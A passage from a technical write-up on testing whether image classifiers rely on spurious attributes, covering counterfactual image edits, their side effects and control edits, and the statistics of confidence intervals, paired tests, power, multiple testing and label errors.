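| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.40 | −0.26 | 0.330 | 0.070 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 75% | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 50% | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.005 | −0.015 |
| Age, smile | 100% | 0.36 | −0.27 | 0.315 | 0.045 |
| Age, smile | 75% | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.110 | 0.070 |
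| Age, smile | 50% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.065 |

With balanced training, the estimated effect of a pacemaker is close to zero. For the balanced age classifier, removing a smile and adding one both lowered the output. If the smile itself were responsible, the two edits should move the output in opposite directions, so a side effect shared by both edits is the more likely cause. Weng and colleagues show examples in which the edits also changed other parts of the face.

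The calculation assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions, and that the classifier relies on the attribute equally in images with and without it. These assumptions can fail. For a pneumothorax classifier trained with a 100% pairing, removing chest drains lowered the output by 0.04, while adding them raised it by 0.22. Either a side effect that raises the output or an editing tool that often leaves part of the drain behind could have caused this difference.

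### Edits steered by the tested classifier

Some methods, including Cohen and colleagues' counterfactual alignment, use the tested classifier to choose the edit. They search for a small change that lowers the classifier's output, and that change may not correspond to anything a person could name.

An edit steered to lower a classifier's score can flip a prediction that ordinary noise of the same size would leave unchanged, because many tiny changes add up. For example, an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of them, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each number by 0.01 is hardly visible. If every change has the sign that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score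 typically moves by about 0.004.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to fool a network, both aim to flip a prediction with a minimal change. On networks without special defences, attacks often produce imperceptible noise, much of which diffusion models can filter out. But methods that limit only the total amount of change often still shift colours or distort shapes.

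A common safeguard is to run a second, separately trained classifier on the edited images:

non-adversarial rate = flips that the second classifier also makes / all flips

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) explains why this check can miss meaningless edits. Classifiers trained on the same data can share weaknesses, so a pattern that fools one may also fool another. In the paper's tests on a hair-colour classifier, an earlier method called SCE had a non-adversarial rate of 96.5%, yet many of its edits added masks and textures that didn't look like a real face.

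The DiDAE paper favors judging edits by retraining the classifier on them and measuring its accuracy on real photographs. Retraining on DiDAE's images closed 35.5% of the gap to perfect average group accuracy, compared with 23.4% for SCE's, although DiDAE had a lower non-adversarial rate, at 82.7%. The comparison is only suggestive, because SCE's result comes from a single run and SCE did better on a simple synthetic dataset. Retraining also tests a whole set of edits together, so it can't show that a particular drop came from the named attribute.

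DiDAE also checks each edit directly. It represents an image as a combination of components, changes one of them and generates a new image. If the tested classifier's prediction flips, the flip counts as verified only if a fresh analysis of the new image confirms that the chosen component moved in the intended direction.

Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats they had trained to associate water jets with fireboats. For the water-jet component, the method predicted 444 flips. The classifier changed its answer on 109 of the generated images, and 92 of those passed the check. For a component labelled "hertfordshire", the method predicted 309 flips, but only 4 passed the check.

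This check detects failed edits but not unintended changes to other components. In photographs of railway cars, edits to a component labelled "tracks" often rearranged the whole scene. Many of the resulting images showed rails with no car, and the classifier labelled them "freight car".

### Checking what the edit changed

Another way to confirm the edit is to use a classifier trained to recognise the named attribute, which should not be the one that guided the edit. Weng and colleagues report that most of their failed edits arose because guidance stops as soon as the guiding classifier's prediction changes, even if the image has hardly changed.

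If an independent attribute classifier finds that 80% of edits succeeded, a tester can divide the measured drop by 0.8. For the toy classifier, a drop of 10.9 points would become 13.6. This correction assumes that failed edits change nothing and that they are no more common in photographs where the background matters. Discarding failed edits instead can also bias the result, because edits may succeed more often on large, clearly visible birds.

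The same kind of classifier can measure side effects. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, introduced the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR) for this purpose:

EPR = average change in the target attribute's score / average change in the other attributes' scores

EPR uses the size of each change and ignores its direction. An EPR of 1 means the other attributes changed, on average, as much as the intended one. The table shows results for celebrity faces. "No edit" means a photograph was passed through the diffusion model without being edited.

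| Attribute | No edit | Best of five earlier methods | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Beard | 0.76 | 2.06 | 2.16 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

Edits to smiling were fairly specific, but even the best edits to noses changed the other attributes almost as much as the nose. A drop in accuracy after a nose edit would therefore be weak evidence that a classifier relies on nose size, because the other changes could have caused it. The differences between the leading methods are less certain, because each figure comes from 32 photographs and the results vary widely between photographs.

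The ratio can also hide a serious side effect. Suppose an edit changes the target's score by 4. If each of ten other attributes changes by 0.4, the EPR is 10. It is also 10 if nine stay the same and one changes by 4. That one change could account for the entire drop if the tested classifier relies on that attribute. Reporting each attribute's change separately avoids this problem.

Other scores cover changes that no attribute classifier measures. LPIPS measures how different two images appear overall, and ArcFace measures whether two faces seem to belong to the same person. Passing a photograph through the diffusion model without an edit gave an ArcFace similarity of 0.94. After CASL's edits to smiling, the similarity was 0.57, so even the most specific edits in the table altered much more than the mouth.

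Human reviewers can notice side effects that nobody thought to score, such as the lifeguard's altered gender. But they can't see the faint patterns that steered edits may contain, so automatic checks are still needed alongside human review.

### Subtracting a control edit

A control edit uses the same tool but leaves the attribute as it was, for example by replacing one lake with another. Its accuracy estimates acc(0, 1), which allows a correction:

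corrected drop = drop after the real edit − drop after the control edit

The table applies this to two classifiers on aligned images. One ignores the background (m = 2.0, b = 0), and the other uses it (m = 1.5, b = 0.5). Both edits remove 0.5 of the bird's evidence.

| | Ignores the background | Uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy after control edit | 93.3% | 93.3% |
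| Accuracy after real edit | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| Measured drop | 4.4 points | 28.6 points |
| Corrected drop | 0 | 24.2 points |
| Attribute's true effect | 0 | 13.6 points |

Subtraction correctly gives zero for the classifier that ignores the background. For the other classifier, the corrected drop is still too large because it includes the interaction: it measures how much the background matters when the bird is already damaged. In this example, subtracting average scores instead of accuracies removes the interaction. The control edit lowers the mean evidence by 0.5 and the real edit lowers it by 1.5. The difference is 1.0, which is exactly how much swapping the background lowers the mean evidence when the bird is intact. A real network may not combine evidence by simple addition, so the interaction can remain in its scores too.

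Flip rates need a different correction. A tester can compare the classifier's answers on the control copy and the edited copy of each photograph, and count how often they differ. The two flip rates alone give only a range for this share. For example, if the control edit flips 5% of predictions and the real edit flips 15%, then with two classes the answers could differ on anywhere from 10% to 20% of photographs, depending on how many flip under both edits.

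Subtraction also fails if the two edits have different side effects. Replacing one lake with another may need less redrawing around the bird than replacing a lake with a forest. If the real edit removes 1.0 of the bird's evidence and the control edit only 0.5, the corrected drop for the classifier that ignores the background is 13.6 − 4.4 = 9.2 points, when it should be zero. A better control would replace the lake with one of a very different colour and texture, so that the tool has to redraw as much of the bird's outline as it does in the real edit. Scoring the side effects of both edits helps check that they match, provided the scores cover the features the classifier uses.

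## How many images does a reliable estimate need?

Even with perfect edits, the tester can only estimate reliance from a limited number of photographs, and another set would give a slightly different result. Adding images reduces this chance error, but not errors caused by the edit's side effects or by one group having harder photographs.

### Accuracy on one group

If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is p and the tester has n images from it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

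SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the tester repeated the measurement with many new sets of images, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true accuracy.

*ExMap* (2024) lists the group sizes for Waterbirds, and *HSFM* (2026) lists them for CelebA and a smaller version, CelebA\*. Developers use the images in the validation set to choose between versions of a classifier.

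| Smallest group | Images | 95% interval at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, test set | 642 | ±3.3 points |
| Waterbirds, validation set | 133 | ±7.4 points |
| CelebA, test set (blond men) | 180 | ±6.3 points |
| CelebA, validation set (blond men) | 182 | ±6.3 points |
| CelebA\*, test set (every group) | 100 | ±8.5 points |

Sagawa and colleagues' standard CelebA network had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With 180 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 48%. Halving the width of an interval requires four times as many images. At 75% accuracy, a margin of ±3 points requires about 800 images, and ±1.5 points requires about 3,200.

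The formula works poorly for very small groups and for accuracies near 0% or 100%. If a classifier gets nine of ten images right, it gives an interval from 71% to 109%, and if it gets all ten right, the interval has no width at all. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), on disagreements between clinical models, found in simulations that such intervals contain the true value less often than they should. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing medical image classifiers across subgroups, use the Wilson interval instead. With z = 1.96 and measured accuracy p, it is

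[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 60% to 98% for nine out of ten and 72% to 100% for ten out of ten.

### Edited pairs need fewer photographs

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of aligned images right and 80% of conflicting ones. The two groups contain different photographs, so their errors add up:

variance of the gap = p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

Measuring this 10-point gap to within ±3 points takes about 1,070 images in each group, or 2,140 in total.

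An edit can produce the same two accuracies from a single set of photographs. Write *a* for the share of predictions that the edit breaks (right to wrong) and *b* for the share it repairs (wrong to right). Each pair then contributes 1, −1 or 0 to the accuracy drop, and

variance of the drop = [a + b − (a − b)²] / n

If the edit breaks 12% of predictions and repairs 2%, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The variance is 0.13/n, so an interval of ±3 points takes about 555 pairs. Pairing helps because a photograph that is easy before the edit is usually easy afterwards too, which cancels much of the variation between photographs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for comparing two language models on the same questions:

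SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

In the example, the correlation between being right before and after the edit is 0.5, which cuts the variance from 0.25/n to 0.13/n.

McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, checks whether such a drop could be due to chance. It ignores every photograph on which the classifier is right both times or wrong both times. If the edit doesn't affect accuracy overall, each remaining photograph is equally likely to be a break or a repair. With B breaks and R repairs, the statistic is

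(B − R)² / (B + R)

McNemar's statistic is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 3.84. With 100 pairs, 12 breaks and 2 repairs, it is (12 − 2)²/(12 + 2), or 7.1. With so few changes, an exact p-value is better. Treating the 14 changes as tosses of a fair coin gives p = 0.013. The drop is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, at 10 ± 7 points.

McNemar's test cannot detect reliance on the attribute if changing the attribute makes as many wrong predictions right as right predictions wrong, however many images the tester uses. This happens with the toy classifier on a balanced test set. The flip rate does detect this reliance, and its interval comes from the formula for a single group. With 555 pairs, the toy classifier's flip rate would be 13.6% ± 2.9 points.

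### Why the reported worst group is usually too low

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on all four groups and the tester has 133 images of each. The measured accuracies will differ by chance, with a standard error of 2.6 points each. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four, which is on average 1.03 standard errors below the true value, so the tester would report about 87.3% instead of 90%.

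The real Waterbirds validation groups contain 467, 466, 133 and 133 images, so the average shortfall would be about 2.1 points. With the larger test set, it would be about 1 point. The average shortfall is close to zero when one group is clearly worse than the others, because chance then rarely changes which group scores lowest.

*Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022), on measuring fairness in hiring, describes the same bias and suggests cross-fitting. The tester splits the images into several parts, picks the group with the lowest accuracy on all but one part, and measures that group's accuracy on the remaining part. The tester repeats this for each part and averages the results. This removes the bias from picking the lowest number, but the estimate can be too high, because the chosen group may not be the true worst one.

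Gaps between the best and worst groups have a similar bias in the other direction. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups. All six summaries of the differences between groups that they tested, including the largest gap and the variance, were too high on average. They correct the variance by subtracting the part due to chance:

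corrected variance = variance of the K measured accuracies − (1/K) Σ SE²

If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% in every group and each group has 50 images, the measured accuracies will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Bell and colleagues judge benchmarks by the spread across groups, which would include this chance variation.

The bootstrap, a common way to get error bars, doesn't solve this problem. It repeatedly resamples the observed images and recalculates the result, which adds a second layer of chance variation. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally sized groups with the same true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. None of 1,000 ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained zero, but 99.7% did after both layers were subtracted. When the groups' true accuracies differed, the subtraction raised the share of intervals containing the true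 variance from 15.4% to 94.9%.

### Twenty images per class

*Spuriosity Rankings* uses ten images at each end of a class's ranking. With that many, a model that gets 90% of the top images and 70% of the bottom ones right has an accuracy gap of 20 points, with a margin of error of roughly ±34 points. Narrowing the margin to ±5 points would take about 460 images at each end, but ImageNet has only about 50 validation images per class. Using 25 at each end would narrow it to ±21 points, but would add images from the middle of the ranking, where the cue differs less.

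The average gap over all 357 classes is much more precise, because the chance errors in different classes largely cancel. Its interval is ±34/√357, or about ±1.8 points. If a model has an average gap of 20 points, we can therefore be confident that it does worse on low-spuriosity images on average, but not that it does so within a particular class.

Averaging over 89 models doesn't fix the estimate for a single class. If the ten lowest-ranked otters happen to include several blurred photographs, most models will get them wrong. Let v be the variance of one model's gap due to the choice of images, and ρ the correlation between two models' chance errors. The average over M models has variance

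v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

With ρ = 0.5, testing 89 models narrows the interval from ±34 to ±24 points, and testing a million would leave it at ±24. Testing more models makes the estimate of the gap on those 20 otter photographs more precise, but it doesn't add any photographs.

The shared images also affect the correlation of 0.69 between models' class gaps, which *Spuriosity Rankings* takes as evidence that models learn the same biases. Two models' gaps would be correlated even if every class had the same true gap, because both models would do badly on the same difficult photographs. A fairer check would compute one model's gaps on half of each class's images and the other model's gaps on the remaining half.

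### The power of a dependence test

A test's power is the probability that it detects a dependence of a given size. For a yes-or-no attribute, a standard approximation gives the number of images needed in each group for 80% power at the 5% significance level:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Accuracy on aligned and conflicting images | Images needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
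| 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| 90% and 88% | about 3,800 |

With 133 images of waterbirds on each background, as in the Waterbirds validation set, a test has only a 23% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this power calculation and a simulation for cases where the two sets of results are correlated.

A non-significant result from a small sample is weak evidence that a classifier ignores an attribute. Reimers and colleagues found no significant link between a sparrow classifier's output and the birds' markings, but they used only 120 images. With that many images, a partial-correlation test at the 5% level would detect a within-class correlation of 0.1 only 19% of the time, and a correlation of 0.25 about 80% of the time.

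In a very large sample, even a tiny dependence can be statistically significant. With all 10,015 images in HAM10000, which Reimers and colleagues used for most of their skin-lesion tests, a partial correlation of 0.026 is significant at the 1% level, although the attribute explains only 0.07% of the within-class variation in the output. The dependence probably exists, but it is too small to matter for most purposes.

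A confidence interval shows whether the gap could be large enough to matter, as well as whether it is significant. Suppose the smallest gap that would matter is 3 points. A measured gap of 2 ± 7 points is not significant, but the interval extends to 9, so a harmful gap remains possible. If the measured gap is 1.0 ± 0.8 points, it is significant, but the tester can conclude that the dependence is small because the whole interval lies below 3.

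The power of a kernel test depends on the shape of the relationship and on the kernel width, so there is no simple formula for it. A tester can measure it by simulation. The tester shuffles the classifier's outputs within each class to remove any dependence, adds a dependence of known strength, and runs the test. After many repetitions, the share of significant results is the power. In one experiment, Penzel and colleagues' tests found the two relevant numbers among 100. This shows that the tests can find a strong cue, but one success is little evidence of how often they would miss a weak one. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* found that its test lost power sharply as subgroups became narrower.

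Testers often don't know in advance how many images they need. Running an ordinary test repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) avoids this by using a test based on betting to find which named concepts a fixed classifier relies on. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, as each new batch of data arrives, bets that the concept and the output are not independent. If they are independent, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop and reject independence as soon as the stake reaches 20.

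### What counts as one observation

An editing tool can make 20 copies of each of 100 photographs, but 2,000 edited copies are not 2,000 independent observations. If the classifier relies heavily on the background in one photograph, it will probably do so in most copies of that photograph. With m copies of each photograph and a correlation ρ between the results for copies of the same one, the variance increases by the design effect:

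design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 2,000 copies provide about as much information as 190 independent pairs. Even an unlimited number of copies would provide only as much as 200.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models that edit computer code, ran each of 36 tasks 13 times and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4. At the highest design effect, 13 runs gave about as much information as one. The study therefore treats the task as the unit of analysis and notes that only more tasks would increase its statistical power.

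In image tests, the corresponding unit is usually the original photograph. Penzel and Denzler blended five coloured patches into each of ten melanoma photographs, so their averages depend on ten photographs, not 50. The 396,000 images in COVAR come from 1,650 originals. The simplest solution is to average the results for each photograph, then calculate the standard error from those averages.

Several X-rays of one patient are likely to resemble one another, so the sample size is the number of patients. Sutariya and Petersen kept one X-ray per patient in their chest X-ray example. They did so to reduce labelling errors, but it also makes the observations more independent. The edits are also a sample, so a result from five patches may not hold for a sixth, however many photographs the tester uses.

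### Testing many attributes

If a classifier ignores 20 attributes and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's method keeps this chance at or below 5%. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, accepting results until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It finds the largest rank i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. This limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%, at least when the tests are independent.

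Suppose five attributes have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.2. Holm's method accepts the first three, because 0.03 is above 0.05/2. The Benjamini–Hochberg method accepts four, because 0.03 is below 0.05 × 4/5. Holm's method is better for reporting individual cues with confidence, and Benjamini–Hochberg is better for listing cues to check with edits.

The correction must cover every test, including the ones the tester decides not to report. *evalci* applies it to all pairs of models for this reason. Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number of tests by comparing each subgroup with its complement instead of with every other subgroup. A stricter threshold lowers statistical power, which is already low for some datasets. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), the racial subgroups were so small that differences between them weren't significant even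 before correction.

Reporting only the largest of many measured gaps, as Hosseini and colleagues did, can considerably overstate the true gap. If 32 cues have no effect and each measured gap has a standard error of 5 points, the largest will average about 10 points. A tester can avoid this by using half the images to find the cue with the largest gap and the other half to measure that cue's gap.

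### Errors in the attribute labels

Automatic attribute labels let a tester use many more images, but wrong labels put some images in the wrong group. In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a network to label gender in CelebA using 5% of the validation set. It correctly labelled 92.7% of blond women and 75.7% of blond men. The labels worked well for training more robust classifiers, but measurement requires more accurate labels.

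CelebA's test set contains 2,480 blond women and 180 blond men. At the same error rates, the network would label 136 of the men and 181 of the women as men, so most of the people it labelled as blond men would be women. If a hair-colour classifier were 41% accurate on blond men and 90% accurate on blond women, a tester relying on these labels would measure about 69% and 89%, a gap of 20 points instead of the true 49.

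In general, if labelling errors are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of each labelled group that belong in the other. Checking a random sample of each labelled group by hand gives estimates of e₁ and e₂, and dividing by the bracket corrects the gap. If the photographs with wrong labels are also unusually hard to classify, the correction can fail. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), which studies disparities between groups when race or ethnicity has to be estimated, proposes a sensitivity analysis and a limit on how large the resulting bias can be.

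### Variation between training runs

Training the same network again with a different random seed gives a slightly different classifier. A claim about a training method therefore requires several training runs, though this isn't necessary for testing one finished classifier.

Published error bars often cover only the variation between training runs. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) calculates its 95% intervals from ten training runs, or five for CelebA, as 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. These intervals leave out uncertainty from the choice of test images, because every run uses the same ones. With only five runs, the multiplier should also be 2.78 instead of 1.96.

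Nam and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 89.8% for their method on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over three runs. The standard error from the runs is 1.3/√3, or about 0.7 points, which gives an interval of ±1.4 points. If the worst group is the 180 blond men, the choice of images adds a standard error of up to 2.3 points. Including it widens the interval to about ±4.7 points, which more training runs would hardly narrow.

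### Getting more out of small groups

When more photographs are unavailable, a tester can borrow information from other groups. Shrinkage pulls each group's measured accuracy towards the overall average, and pulls small groups the most:

estimate = w × group accuracy + (1 − w) × overall accuracy

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across groups. Suppose τ is 10 points, overall accuracy is 85%, and a classifier classifies 60% of a group's images correctly. The estimate for that group is about 70% if it has 20 images and 60.5% if it has 642.

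*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends this to groups defined by several attributes, such as age and sex. It estimates an effect for each attribute and each combination, then shrinks these effects by amounts chosen to minimise the estimated overall error. It matched strong earlier methods on single datasets and improved on them in some cases with several attributes. Adding other users' results for the same model made its estimates more accurate in every setting tested. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found that three methods of this kind gave substantially better estimates than measuring each group separately. *Model-based metrics* (2021) fits a statistical model of the classifier's scores to all groups and calculates each group's performance from it.

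These methods reduce the average error over many groups, but they can hide low accuracy on the group that matters most here. If the classifier in the example really is 60% accurate on the small group because it relies on the background, shrinkage makes that reliance look smaller. Testers should also report the unadjusted accuracy.

Synthetic test data is another option. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues train a generator on the whole test set, use it to create many new cases from a small group, and run the model on those. For groups defined by two attributes, the average error of the performance estimates was 11.9, compared with 20.3 using real test data alone. Training several generators gives an interval, which contained the true value more often than bootstrap intervals did. The experiments used tables of medical and financial data, and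 van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail when a group has only a handful of cases. In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025), the best generator gave more accurate estimates than small real samples in 72–84% of subgroups.

Neither result shows that synthetic photographs would work as well for measuring reliance on an attribute. A generator has to learn what a rare group looks like from the same few examples, or from other groups. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) found that models trained on the output of a single generator did particularly poorly on small groups, although combining several generators helped. A generator trained on few images of waterbirds on land may draw them badly or put water in the background. Testing a classifier on thousands of such images would give a narrow interval, but the estimate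 could be far from the classifier's accuracy on real waterbirds on land.
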